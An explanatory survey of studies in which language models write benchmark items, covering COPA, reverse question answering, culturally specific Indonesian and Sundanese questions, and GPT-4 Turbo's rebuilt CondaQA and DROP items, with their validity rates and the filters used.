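Questions for SQuAD, NewsQA and QuAC need only a right answer. A multiple-choice item also needs a wrong answer that is tempting enough to test something but still clearly wrong. The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA) is a set of 1,000 such items about everyday causes and effects. When researchers had eleven language models from 2022 to 2024 write new COPA items, even the best model produced a valid one less than half the time.

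### The less plausible alternative

A COPA item consists of a premise, a question about its cause or result, and two alternatives, one more plausible than the other. Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012) give two examples in *SemEval-2012 Task 7*. In one, a man lost his balance on a ladder, and the possible results are that he fell off it or climbed up it. In the other, a man fell unconscious, and the possible causes are that an assailant struck him on the head or took his wallet.

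The writer begins with a cause and its effect, which become the premise and the more plausible alternative. The less plausible alternative is harder to write because it must be related to the premise in topic or time without being a convincing cause or effect. The wallet alternative works well because robbers may both hit people and take their wallets, but losing a wallet doesn't knock anyone out. If the wrong alternative were about the weather, a program could find the right one by checking which words tend to appear near those in the premise. Gordon and colleagues list five early systems that relied largely on such word statistics and scored between 58.8% and 65.4%. Guessing gives 50%, and people score about 99%.

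The wrong alternative can also be too plausible, which leaves the item with two right answers. According to *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), COPA's designers meant both alternatives to be at least slightly plausible, so the writer has to make the wrong one plausible without making it as plausible as the right one.

Researchers, not crowdworkers, wrote COPA's 1,000 items. Two people then answered each item. The two disagreed on only 26, which the researchers replaced. Writing COPA items therefore tests whether a model can meet an expert standard, rather than whether it can follow a crowdworker's instructions.

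### Three examples and no instructions

Roemmele and Gordon, who had both worked on the original COPA, tested eleven open models from six families in *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024). The models ranged in size from Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, to BLOOM, with 176 billion. Each prompt contained no instructions, only three COPA items with the alternatives labelled "More Plausible Alternative" and "Less Plausible Alternative". It ended with the word "Premise:", and the model continued from there. Each model received 1,000 prompts, half for causes and half for results, each with a different set of examples.

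At least 97.6% of each model's outputs had the right form, whereas GPT-2 had usually failed to produce the right form when given the instructions for SNLI and SQuAD. These models were newer and mostly much larger than GPT-2, but the complete examples probably helped too. The models also copied little, and any existing COPA items they reproduced came from the prompt.

### The human check

Roemmele and Gordon counted an item as valid if people chose the alternative that the model had marked as more plausible. They sampled 300 items from each model, or 3,300 in total. An expert on their team first read each item with the model's answer visible and judged whether that answer was more plausible. The expert approved 1,033 items. Two workers on Prolific then answered each of these without seeing the model's answer, and for 914 items both chose the same answer as the model.

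The table gives each model's share of valid items, accuracy on the original COPA test, and self-consistency. Self-consistency is how often a model, when answering its own items, chooses the alternative it had marked as right.

| Model | Accuracy on COPA | Self-consistency | Valid items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98% | 86% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 94% | 78% | 31% |
| Phi-2 | 90% | 83% | 44% |
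| Llama 2 13B | 85% | 75% | 33% |
| MPT-30B | 85% | 70% | 30% |
| Falcon-40B | 84% | 73% | 34% |
| Llama 2 7B | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| MPT-7B | 66% | 60% | 22% |
| BLOOM-176B | 58% | 59% | 23% |
| Falcon-7B | 54% | 51% | 11% |
| BLOOM-7B | 53% | 51% | 10% |

A single expert made 95% of the rejections, and the Prolific workers never saw those items. Crowdworkers alone might have accepted more of them. The original COPA items were not screened this way after they were written, but two people agreed on 97% of them, so the models were well below the human standard.

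Many invalid items had two answers that were about equally good. For the premise "I ate the moldy bread", Falcon-7B marked "I vomited" as the more plausible result and "I developed an unusual stomachache" as the less plausible one. Other items had no good answer. For a premise about a woman contracting polio, BLOOM-7B gave eating ice cream as the more plausible cause and running into a car as the less plausible one.

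One of COPA's original authors read the valid items and judged 45% to 66% of each model's good enough for the benchmark. For Llama 2 70B, the accepted items were about 29% of everything it wrote. One rejected item, from Falcon-40B, said that a woman was arrested and gave two possible causes, that she stole something or that she was a zombie. The item has a clear right answer, but the wrong one is too absurd to test anything. In a better item from the same model, a reader was puzzled by a joke, and the choices were that the reader looked up the explanation or laughed.

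The valid items were also easier than the originals. Ten of the eleven models scored between 1 and 11 percentage points higher on them than on COPA. Roemmele and Gordon suggest that this is because generated text keeps to the most common patterns in the original data. Weak wrong alternatives like the zombie may also have contributed. The models still ranked in a similar order to their order on COPA, so the items that passed the human check would have been useful for comparing models.

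### What self-consistency misses

To measure self-consistency, Roemmele and Gordon relabeled the alternatives as 1 and 2 in random order and put four worked COPA examples before each item. The scores ranged from 51%, about the same as guessing, to 86%.

The results suggest that discarding items on which a model's answer differs from the one it marked as correct would have improved the dataset very little. Llama 2 70B chose its marked answer on 86% of its items, but people judged only 46% of all its items valid. It chose the marked answer for nearly all of the valid items, so it must also have done so for about three quarters of the invalid ones. By this estimate, discarding the mismatches would have raised the share of valid items from 46% to only about 53%.

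The format of the check is partly to blame, because the model has to choose between two alternatives and can't mark both or neither as right. On the moldy bread item, a model that guessed would still agree with the marked answer half the time. Asking separately whether each alternative is a plausible result could reveal the problem, though Roemmele and Gordon did not test this.

### Answering skill and writing skill

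Models that answered COPA items more accurately also wrote better ones. Roemmele and Gordon measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Accuracy on COPA had a correlation of 0.97 with self-consistency and 0.87 with validity.

These correlations do not show that skill at answering causes skill at writing. The models differ in size, training data and training method, any of which could improve both. Phi-2, for example, is the smallest of the eleven but ranks third in answering and second in validity. Microsoft trained it on text selected or generated to be dense in commonsense knowledge, which would plausibly help with both tasks. Several models also belong to the same families, so the eleven are not independent cases.

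The correlation for self-consistency is especially unsurprising, because that test consists of answering COPA-style questions. A model that can't answer them will score near 50% whether its own items are good or bad.

High correlations also don't measure how good models are at either skill. Llama 2 70B ranks first at both, answering 98% of items correctly and writing valid items 46% of the time. Testing for a causal link would require training one model further on answering COPA and checking whether the items it writes improve. BART, at least, learned little about writing questions from being trained on labelling and answering.

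### Writing a question for a given answer

A COPA writer can choose any premise, but in reverse question answering the model is given an answer and must write a question that fits it. *Reverse Question Answering* (Balepur, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on both this task and ordinary question answering, using 3,443 pairs of questions and answers. The answers were 900 plain numbers, 743 numbers with some text (such as "523 AD") and 1,800 facts, half of them obscure.

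When the answer was a number, the models were much better at answering questions than at writing them, by more than 80 percentage points in some cases. When the answer was a fact, they were slightly better at writing questions in 31 of 32 comparisons. GPT-4o graded most of the written questions and agreed with human judges 90% of the time. A smaller set of human judgements showed the same pattern.

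When asked for a question with the answer 488, GPT-4 wrote "What is the sum of the first eight prime numbers?" Given that question in a new prompt, it correctly answered 77. Claude 3 Opus, asked for a question with the answer "127 countries", wrote one about how many members of the United Nations have no veto in the Security Council. It then correctly answered 188. Opus answered its own invalid questions correctly in 33% of cases, so lack of knowledge was not the only reason for the bad questions.

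Many of the failed questions for plain numbers involved several steps, like the one about primes. Llama 3 70B also wrote 379 duplicate questions for plain numbers even though the required answer kept changing, and a question with only one answer cannot be right for two different numbers.

Self-checking works much better for these questions, which have numerical answers, than for COPA. The builder can discard any question where the model's answer differs from the intended one. A bad question passes only if the model's wrong answer happens to match the intended number, which Balepur and colleagues found to be rare. COPA items have only two possible answers, so a bad one can easily pass by chance.

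The same check can discard good items. When items about obscure facts failed, it was usually because the model wrote a valid question and then answered it incorrectly. Removing every failed item would therefore remove many of the hard questions and make the dataset easier.

The check also seems to work better as a separate step. Balepur and colleagues tried using a single prompt to have GPT-4 write a question, answer it, and verify that its answer matched the intended one. This did not close the gap. Neither did giving the model five examples or asking it to think step by step, although step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by about 15 points. A model that has just seen the intended answer may tend to confirm it.

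These results don't carry over directly to reading comprehension, where the passage supplies the material. In *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025), several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote questions from passages on pregnancy and infant care. Human annotators judged 50 questions per model and found that at least 94% met each quality criterion. The answers varied more in quality.

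### The generative AI paradox

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models can produce good text without a matching ability to understand it, while people usually need to understand something before they can produce it. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. The models wrote responses and, in a separate test, tried to choose the right response from a list. On ten of the datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing and worse at choosing, and on seven of those ten, both models did.

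GPT-4's accuracy in choosing the right summary of a news article depended heavily on the wrong options. It was 100% when they were off topic but only 19% when they were wrong in subtle ways. People remained accurate with both kinds.

In another test, West and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write texts and then answer multiple-choice questions about them. For example, the models wrote an article to fit a summary and then had to pick the best summary of that article. The models made frequent errors, and people who read the same texts did better. West and colleagues did not test how well people answer questions about their own writing, but assumed they would be almost perfect at it.

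COPA seems to show the opposite of the paradox. Llama 2 70B came within about two points of human accuracy at answering but was far behind COPA's human writers at writing items. But West and colleagues asked for one good response, while a COPA writer must also write one that is subtly wrong. GPT-4's 19% suggests that a model could write a tempting alternative without being able to tell whether it is wrong.

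The direction of the gap also varies in newer image models. *GIR-Bench* (2025) and *GENIUS* (2026) both describe models that often understand what a picture should contain but fail to draw it. Neither writing nor judging is therefore consistently the stronger ability across models.

### Tests on newer models

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, had models write an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme. In a separate prompt, they asked the same model whether its text was an example. They scaled the rate of disagreement so that 0 means no disagreement and 1 means as much as guessing would produce. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04. Before scaling, the rate was about 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini.

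Self-consistency on one task did not guarantee it on another. Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write new questions related to an exam question, answer them correctly or with a deliberate small error, and then grade the answers. On the same scale, o3-mini scored 0.66, so about a third of its grades differed from what was expected. Models sometimes gave unexpected grades to good items. Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but did not accept that answer when grading it.

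Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested models as recent as GPT-5.1. In one task, a model received 15 words and a rule, such as having a double letter. It either listed all the words that fit or judged them one at a time. When GPT-5.1 had to respond immediately, its F1 score was 0.26 higher when judging than when listing. The gap almost disappeared when it could reason first.

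Reasoning helped less when there was no simple rule to apply. When the models wrote tests to check whether a program was correct, reasoning reduced Claude Opus's gap from 0.27 to 0.10 but did not improve GPT-5.1's results.

The most common error was omitting correct answers. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, models detected a wrong entry six to seven times as often as a missing one. The moldy bread item has the same kind of fault, since its key accepts only one of two reasonable answers. If this result carries over to commonsense questions, a model reviewing its own items will tend to miss a second correct answer, the fault that makes multiple-choice items hardest to write.

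None of these studies had a newer model write COPA items. Current models would very probably do better than Llama 2 70B's 46%, but how much better is unknown.

### Checking against something other than the writer

Dataset builders often use further model calls to filter generated items, as Gill and colleagues did when they rebuilt two reading datasets, CondaQA and DROP, with GPT-4 Turbo. If the same model writes and filters the items, the filter can distort comparisons between models. If a builder keeps only the items where that model's answer matches the answer key, the model will score about 100% on the finished test, while other models will lose points wherever they disagree with it, even when it is wrong.

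Even without such a filter, the writer can have an advantage. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied benchmarks, mainly for translation, in which a model wrote the inputs and scored the outputs. The bias was strong enough for each model to rank itself first. Roemmele and Gordon's valid items show no such consistent advantage. Six of the eleven models were more accurate on their own valid items than on the valid items from all eleven combined, three were less accurate, and two were equally accurate. This may be because people had checked the answers to those items.

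Chen and colleagues show how much an outside reference can help. They discarded any model-written set of program tests that rejected a program known to be correct. Before this filtering, the tests from most of the models wrongly rejected between 58% and 92% of correct programs. Afterwards they rejected about 5% or less, although only 5% to 39% of the test sets remained. Commonsense questions have no program to run, so the closest equivalent is an answer from a person who has not seen the answer key. COPA's researchers collected two such answers for every item.

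## Commonsense questions in Indonesian and Sundanese

COPA's items rely on knowledge that people almost anywhere share, such as what happens to a man who loses his balance on a ladder, but other commonsense knowledge is local. In *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024) had people and GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, write multiple-choice questions about daily life in Indonesia from the same list of concepts. The questions were in Indonesian, the national language, and Sundanese, which has about 34 million speakers but little text for models to train on. GPT-4 Turbo made many more errors in Sundanese than in Indonesian, and in both languages it tended to write more general questions than people did.

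### The human writers

Putri and colleagues recruited twelve native speakers from Java and Bali, six for each language. All had built language datasets before and had lived in their language's region for at least 15 years, so they were better qualified than typical crowdworkers.

The question writers worked from 750 fairly general concepts, such as "duck" or "lime leaves", with 150 in each of five categories: culinary, place, culture, history and activity. For each concept, two writers per language each wrote a question that contained it, with one right answer and four wrong ones, at least one of them tempting. This gave 1,500 questions per language. The questions had to concern daily life or culture in Indonesia, and the writers had to rely on their own knowledge instead of searching the internet.

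Some early drafts broke these rules. One question was which type of restaurant is the most famous in the world. Another was what people usually do at a train station, and its writer marked "accompany friends/relatives" as right and getting on and off the train as wrong. Reviewers sent such questions back for correction and discussed the common faults with all the writers.

The other five writers in each language then answered every question and flagged any that seemed ambiguous. Putri and colleagues removed a question only if more than three people flagged it, and the final sets contain 2,997 questions. The work cost over $3,000, or a little more than $1 per question.

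### Adapting English questions and writing new ones

Putri and colleagues used the models in two ways. One was to adapt CommonsenseQA, an English dataset written by crowdworkers, with questions that often assume life in the United States. GPT-3.5 Turbo checked which concepts were relevant to Indonesia, and GPT-4 Turbo rewrote about 2,000 questions that had a foreign concept, name or place. GPT-4 Turbo replaced "snow" with volcanic ashfall and "beaver" with the Komodo dragon, which it also used to replace many other concepts.

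In a trial, adapting the questions directly into Sundanese produced errors in 90% of the samples. GPT-4 Turbo replaced "bald eagle" with a real bird, the Javan hawk-eagle, in Indonesian, but with a made-up "garuda puspa", or "eagle flower", in Sundanese. Putri and colleagues therefore translated the adapted Indonesian questions into Sundanese with Google's translation service.

The other method was closer to replacing the human writers. GPT-4 Turbo received a category and up to five of the writers' concepts, and for each concept it wrote a new question with five answer options directly in the target language. After removing duplicates and questions that left out the concept, Putri and colleagues had 1,063 questions in Indonesian and 1,183 in Sundanese.

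### Errors by language

They then checked 158 adapted and 300 new questions in each language. The table gives the share of these questions with no errors, not even a typo.

| Version | Indonesian questions | Sundanese questions | Indonesian options | Sundanese options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted from English | 75% | 15% | 63% | 39% |
| Newly written | 69% | 51% | 93% | 59% |

This standard is stricter than validity, because a question with a typo can still have the right answer. If typos are ignored, 86% of the new Indonesian questions and 67% of the new Sundanese ones pass. There is no equivalent figure for the human writers, whose errors the reviewers had already corrected.

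Most of the adapted Sundanese questions failed because of bad translation or awkward sentences. Among the new questions, the share without errors was 18 percentage points lower in Sundanese than in Indonesian. About three quarters of that difference came from awkward sentences and from Indonesian words in Sundanese text. For the answer options, the difference was 34 points, nearly all of it from options in the wrong language.

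For 5.7% of the new questions in Indonesian and 8.3% in Sundanese, the answer options were invalid, usually because none was correct. With 300 questions per language, that gap could easily be chance. However, Putri and colleagues recorded only one kind of error per set of options, so some of the sets marked as being in the wrong language in the Sundanese data may have been invalid too.

### Two questions about crackers

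One of the culinary concepts was *kerupuk*, or crackers. GPT-4 Turbo and one of the Indonesian writers produced these questions, translated here into English:

| | GPT-4 Turbo | Human writer |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What are crackers usually made from? | What are *rambak* crackers made of? |
| Options | Wheat flour, rice flour, tapioca flour, corn flour, potato flour | Animal skin, animal tongue, animal intestines, rice, rice flour |
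| Marked answer | Tapioca flour | Animal skin |

Both questions are reasonable, and GPT-4 Turbo's still requires some knowledge of Indonesian food. But the human writer chose a cracker that is an exception to the rule that crackers usually contain flour, so someone who knows only the rule would probably choose rice flour and be wrong.

The other published pairs show a similar difference. For "mountain", GPT-4 Turbo asked where mountains are usually located, while the human writer asked which mountain is the highest in Indonesia. For "era", GPT-4 Turbo asked which era began with the end of the Cold War, and the answer was "post-Cold War era". The human writer asked how long the New Order lasted in Indonesia.

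GPT-4 Turbo's question about Balinese dances was locally relevant but had two right answers. Pendet and Kecak were both options, but only Kecak was marked correct, although the human-written question on the same concept gives Pendet as a dance from Bali. Human writers also made mistakes, such as listing "carrots" as an option in a question about what villagers do after a successful harvest.

### Vocabulary and difficulty

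Putri and colleagues also found that the human writers had a more varied vocabulary, using 8,596 different words to GPT-4 Turbo's 6,677. This is weak evidence, because the human sets have 27% to 41% more questions, and a larger set tends to contain more different words. It is more telling that people used local terms that GPT-4 Turbo did not, such as *cimol*, a street food made from tapioca flour.

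The models tested generally scored higher on GPT-4 Turbo's questions than on the human-written ones. Errors in the answer key would tend to lower scores on GPT-4 Turbo's questions, so they can't explain the gap. The gap was particularly large for MistralOrca, a small model trained mainly on English, which suggests that many of GPT-4 Turbo's questions require little local knowledge. But MistralOrca's developers had tuned it on text from GPT-4, so the similar style of GPT-4 Turbo's questions may also have helped it. The gap was smaller for stronger models, especially OpenAI's.

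### Language, knowledge and a preference for general questions

At least three things could explain why GPT-4 Turbo's questions fell short of the human ones. The model may have had a weak command of the language, lacked local knowledge, or tended to write general questions even when it had that knowledge.

The error counts are good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo's Sundanese is weaker than its Indonesian. It worked from the same concepts in both languages, and most of the additional errors in Sundanese were language errors. But weak language skills can't be the main reason it wrote general questions, because it also wrote them in Indonesian, which it handled fairly well.

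Lack of knowledge is harder to rule out. In a sample of 100 Indonesian questions by the human writers, GPT-4 Turbo answered 75% correctly without seeing the options and about 90% with them. It therefore knew the answers to most of the questions, but recalling what *rambak* crackers contain is easier than thinking of them as a topic for a question.

Most of the model's wrong answers were too general. Asked in Indonesian which dishes people eat with chopsticks, it listed Japanese, Korean and Chinese food and left out common Indonesian noodle dishes. Asked where there are many villas, it named Bali, Tuscany and Provence. It might have given local answers if the questions had mentioned Indonesia. *IndoCulture* (Koto, Mahendra and colleagues, 2024) found that naming the location improved models' accuracy on questions about Indonesian culture, especially for larger models like GPT-4.

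The prompt probably also contributed. The human writers were asked for questions about local life and culture, and reviewers returned drafts that were too general. GPT-4 Turbo was asked only for an "Indonesian commonsense" question on a topic, and nobody returned its drafts. When it was instructed to adapt English questions to make them relevant to Indonesia, it turned one about the Blue Ridge Mountains into one about which province contains Mount Bromo. But the English original already named a specific mountain range, so GPT-4 Turbo did not have to come up with that kind of question itself.

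The data can therefore separate the language problem from missing knowledge and from a preference for general questions, but they can't fully separate those two from each other. For Indonesian, the preference seems the better explanation. The Sundanese results are harder to explain. Models scored 10 to 20 points lower than in Indonesian, and they may have misunderstood the questions or not known the answers. A useful test would be to translate the human writers' Sundanese questions into Indonesian and see whether the scores rise. Another would be to ask GPT-4 Turbo explicitly for questions that only locals could answer, and count how many are valid.

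Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge more directly in *TALES*, starting from stories instead of questions. Six models wrote stories set in India, in English and 13 Indian languages, and local annotators marked the errors. The researchers then turned these errors into questions for the models. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 76% of the questions about errors in its own English stories, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 78%. In the Indian languages, the figures were 57% and 72%. The models thus often answered correctly about facts they had got wrong in a story, though lucky guesses account for part of these scores because some questions had only two options or were multiple choice.

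Their results also suggest that weaker language tends to come with more generic content. Stories in less-resourced languages had more errors overall, but fewer cultural inaccuracies and fewer references to local food, customs and places. Llama 3.3 made the fewest errors per story of the six models but included the fewest local references. Counting only errors can therefore favour a model that leaves out local detail.

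Models may also prefer general questions even when writing about well-documented countries. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) compares questions written by people with questions that Llama 3 8B wrote while playing someone from the same country. In the examples about family life in Canada, the human question is why children no longer play together outdoors, and Llama's is how to handle "the complexities of blended families and step-parenting". These are only examples, and the model is small, but missing knowledge or a less-resourced language is unlikely to explain a general question about Canada.

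### Stronger models and other languages

In *Synthetic Data Generation for Culturally Nuanced Commonsense Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages*, Pranida, Genadi and Koto (2025) tested newer models in Sundanese and Javanese. Each item was a four-sentence story with a right and a wrong ending. The prompt gave the models a local topic, such as weddings or traditional games, and five examples with local details. Two native speakers rated 50 items per source in each language, scoring fluency from 0 to 5. An item counted as correct or culturally relevant only if both agreed.

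| Writer | Sundanese: fluency | Correct | Culturally relevant | Javanese: fluency | Correct | Culturally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 80% | 96% | 4.5 | 96% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.4 | 86% | 92% | 4.3 | 92% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4 | 56% | 70% | 4.3 | 54% | 44% |
| Native speakers | 5.0 | 100% | 96% | 5.0 | 100% | 66% |

GPT-4o and Claude roughly matched the native speakers on cultural relevance but not on fluency. This fits the idea that a more specific prompt can overcome much of the preference for general content. But the rating only measures whether an item is relevant to the culture, so a story that mentions a local dish could score as well as one that depends on knowing how to cook it.

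The native speakers' perfect scores for correctness are also partly due to filtering. Pranida and colleagues had already discarded human stories for which a second person chose the wrong ending, which removed 71 of the 600 Javanese stories (12%) but only five of the 600 Sundanese ones. Before filtering, the human stories in Javanese may have been no more accurate than GPT-4o's.

Models do better when a passage supplies the knowledge. For *MultiWikiQA* (Smart, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote reading questions from Wikipedia articles in 306 languages. Volunteers rated how natural the questions sounded in 30 of these languages, including Faroese and Bashkir, and the average rating was above "mostly natural" in every one. They did not judge whether the answers were right. In *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026), however, the researchers did not consider GPT-4o mini's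 Bavarian high quality, even though it was better than that of eight other models.

Better models don't necessarily improve in language and cultural knowledge at the same rate. In *Polyglot Teachers* (2026), a native speaker rated Tagalog text written by several models. Models that ranked higher on the paper's overall quality measure were consistently more accurate about Filipino culture, but not always more fluent.

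The newest models are much better at some of these languages. In *Does System One Transfer?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 classified text in Indonesian regional languages more accurately than the other models tested, with average F1 scores between 0.77 and 0.89. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) gives Gemini 3 Flash 91.0 for translation through widely used languages and 89.9 for a group that includes Southeast Asian ones. For African and South American languages with little text, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 and the next-best model scored 43.7. Stronger models are therefore probably closing the language gap faster for Sundanese than for many smaller languages. Neither study had models write questions, so the results don't show whether current models would produce a question about *rambak* crackers.

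It is also hard to find people to check the items. *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (2025) describes using models to write conversations in many languages, which moved the main expense from writing to evaluation. The researchers could not find enough speakers of each language, so they used GPT-4o as a judge. This is risky for the languages in which human evaluators are hardest to find. In *UPDESH* (2025), a study of synthetic data in 13 Indian languages, people and models disagreed notably about the fluency of text in a less-resourced language.

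## CondaQA and DROP rebuilt with GPT-4 Turbo

GPT-4 Turbo's Indonesian questions were mostly correct but easier than the human ones. Gill and colleagues got a similar result when they used the model to rebuild two English reading datasets, CondaQA and DROP. After many revisions of the prompts, most of the model's items were valid, and researchers who compared them blind with the originals liked both about equally. But most of the language models tested scored higher on GPT-4 Turbo's items than on the human ones. The size of the gap is quite uncertain, because the samples were small and the human DROP questions were unusually hard.

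### What the two datasets test

CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what follows from a negated statement. Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022) collected 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages that contain a negation cue, such as "not", "lack", "rarely" or the prefix in "illegal". Each question has to be about an implication of the negation rather than just what the passage states. For example, one passage mentions that adult manatees lack incisors, canines and premolars, and the question is whether a skull with premolars could belong to an adult manatee.

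GPT-4 Turbo was compared with a well-managed team of crowdworkers. The 36 people who wrote CondaQA had passed a 12-question exam on the instructions, and they received personal feedback in more than 15 rounds over about seven months. Creative workers earned bonuses of $10 to $15. Nangia and colleagues had found that this kind of training and feedback leads to harder questions.

DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as adding, counting and sorting. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DROP*, had crowdworkers write 96,567 questions, many about reports of American football games and history articles. In one passage, a painting sells for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million, and the question asks for the difference. An older reading model called BiDAF tried to answer each question as the workers wrote, and they could submit only the questions it got wrong. BiDAF wrongly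 answered "$16.3 million" to the painting question. Gill and colleagues deliberately left this step out when they had GPT-4 Turbo write its version, because building a test around one model's failures can cause its own problems.

### Contrast sets and bundle consistency

A model can answer an item correctly for the wrong reason, for instance by relying on an annotation artifact. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed contrast sets to catch this. A contrast set is a group of items made by slightly editing an existing one, usually so that the right answer changes but any give-away words stay. Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten SNLI premises worked in much the same way. Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, including DROP, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests.

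They advised dataset builders to write the edits themselves, because the distinctions are hard to explain to crowdworkers. They also doubted that a program could write the edits, since changing a text so that the right answer changes usually requires being able to do the task.

CondaQA has such edits throughout. One passage describes a fire that destroyed nearly everything the musician Parsons owned, with the exception of a guitar and an automobile. The table shows the three kinds of edit; the wording of the paraphrase and affirmative edits is invented.

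| Version | Content of the passage | Could Parsons use his guitar after the fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nearly everything burned, with the exception of a guitar and an automobile | Yes |
| Paraphrase edit (same meaning, different cue) | Nearly everything burned, and only a guitar and an automobile survived | Yes |
| Scope edit (the negation applies to something else) | Nearly everything burned, including a guitar, with the exception of an automobile | No |
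| Affirmative edit (no negation) | Everything burned, including a guitar and an automobile | No |

A question and its four passages form a bundle. Bundle consistency is the share of bundles in which a model answers the question correctly for every passage:

bundle consistency = bundles with all four answers right / all bundles

A model that always answers "yes" gets half of the Parsons answers right but no credit for the bundle. Across CondaQA, always giving the most common answer yields an accuracy of 47.8% and a consistency of only 1.4%. Consistency can also be low for models that do fairly well. If a model had an 80% chance of being right on each passage, and its errors were independent, it would get all four passages right in only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the bundles. Ravichander and colleagues reported human accuracy of 91.9% and consistency of 81.6%, while their best model in 2022 reached 73.3%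 and 42.2%.

DROP's contrast set includes compositional edits, which add a reasoning step to the question. One original question asks how much more a Basquiat painting sold for in 2007 than another did in 2008. The edited version asks how much more one sold for in 2016 than those two combined. A DROP bundle is a question and its compositional edit, both about the same passage. Temporal edits instead change the order or dates of events in the passage.

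### The crowdworkers' instructions as a prompt

Gill and colleagues used the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and first prompted it with the instructions the crowdworkers had received. For each promising prompt, one of the three researchers read 16 outputs and counted how many met the dataset's guidelines. CondaQA's full instructions, which cover the edits as well as the question, produced 3 valid questions out of 16. The part about questions produced 4 on its own, and DROP's instructions produced 10.

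The results for CondaQA's edits varied widely. The instructions for paraphrases alone gave 15 valid edits out of 16, those for affirmative edits gave 13, and those for scope edits gave 4. The full instructions gave no valid scope edits.

Gill and colleagues conclude that guidelines written for people make poor prompts. Their results support this for CondaQA's questions and scope edits but are more mixed elsewhere. Their first DROP prompt written from scratch produced 4 valid questions, compared with 10 from the crowdworkers' instructions, and their first affirmative-edit prompt produced 12 valid edits instead of 13. The improvements came mostly from later additions, especially the filters. It isn't clear that the crowdworkers' instructions had to be replaced, because none of the recorded rounds combined them with those filters.

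### Guided steps, spare candidates and filters

The new CondaQA prompt split the task into steps. Given a passage and a negation cue, GPT-4 Turbo identified what was negated, rewrote the statement without the negation, worked out what the negation implied, and then wrote a question. The answer had to change if the negation was removed. Of the 16 questions produced this way, 6 were valid.

The next change was to overgenerate and filter. GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight questions for each passage, and further calls to the model checked each question against one requirement at a time. The program kept the first question that passed every check. The table shows counts for both datasets under each successive prompt, calculated from the published percentages.

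| Dataset | Prompt | Valid questions |
|---|---|---|
| CondaQA | Crowdworkers' full instructions | 3 of 16 |
| CondaQA | Crowdworkers' instructions for questions only | 4 of 16 |
| CondaQA | New prompt with guided steps | 6 of 16 |
| CondaQA | Eight candidates, with filters for questions that miss the negation, ask for a plain fact or have the wrong type of answer | 11 of 16 |
| CondaQA | Another filter, for questions that restate the negation | 13 of 16 |
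| CondaQA | Examples of reasoning types added | 6 of 16 |
| CondaQA | Final check, without those examples | 83 of 114 (72.8%) |
| DROP | Crowdworkers' instructions | 10 of 16 |
| DROP | New prompt | 4 of 16 |
| DROP | Eight candidates, with a filter for simple questions | 5 of 16 |
| DROP | Filters for double questions and wrong types of answer | 7 of 16 |
| DROP | Examples of nine reasoning types added | 12 of 16 |
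| DROP | Another filter, for questions that need outside knowledge | 16 of 16 |
| DROP | Final check | 102 of 115 (88.7%) |

If each of the eight candidates for a passage had a 37.5% chance of being valid (the rate before filtering), and the chances were independent, about 98% of passages would have at least one valid question. The final rate for CondaQA was 73%, so either the filters let bad questions through or some passages repeatedly led to bad questions, and probably both happened.

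Adding examples of reasoning types raised the number of valid questions from 7 to 12 for DROP but cut it from 13 to 6 for CondaQA. A change that helps with one dataset can therefore hurt with another, and someone building a third dataset would probably have to repeat most of this trial and error.

In the end, 96.5% of paraphrase edits and 98.2% of affirmative edits were valid. Scope edits took ten rounds to reach 88.6%. They improved when GPT-4 Turbo first wrote a question whose answer was the thing being negated, then edited the sentence to change that answer. In one valid edit, adult manatees lack molars instead of incisors, canines and premolars. One failed edit changed the description of the volcano Pinatubo from inconspicuous to inconspicuous "except to a few local geologists", which left the negation attached to the same volcano.

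For DROP, 86% of temporal edits were valid, but only 65% of compositional edits were. One original question was how many field goals Cairo Santos made in a game. GPT-4 Turbo added the condition "if the total number of field goals in the game was 5", which provides a fact but requires no additional reasoning.

A CondaQA bundle needs a valid question and three valid edits, so even small failure rates add up. If the faults were independent, about 61% of bundles would be entirely valid (0.728 × 0.965 × 0.982 × 0.886).

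### Sixteen valid items out of sixteen

All 16 questions sampled from the last DROP prompt were valid, yet 11% of its questions failed the larger check. Chance alone could explain the difference. If each question has an 88.7% chance of being valid, the chance that 16 in a row are valid is 0.887¹⁶, or about 0.15. Even if only 83% of questions were valid, the chance would be about one in twenty.

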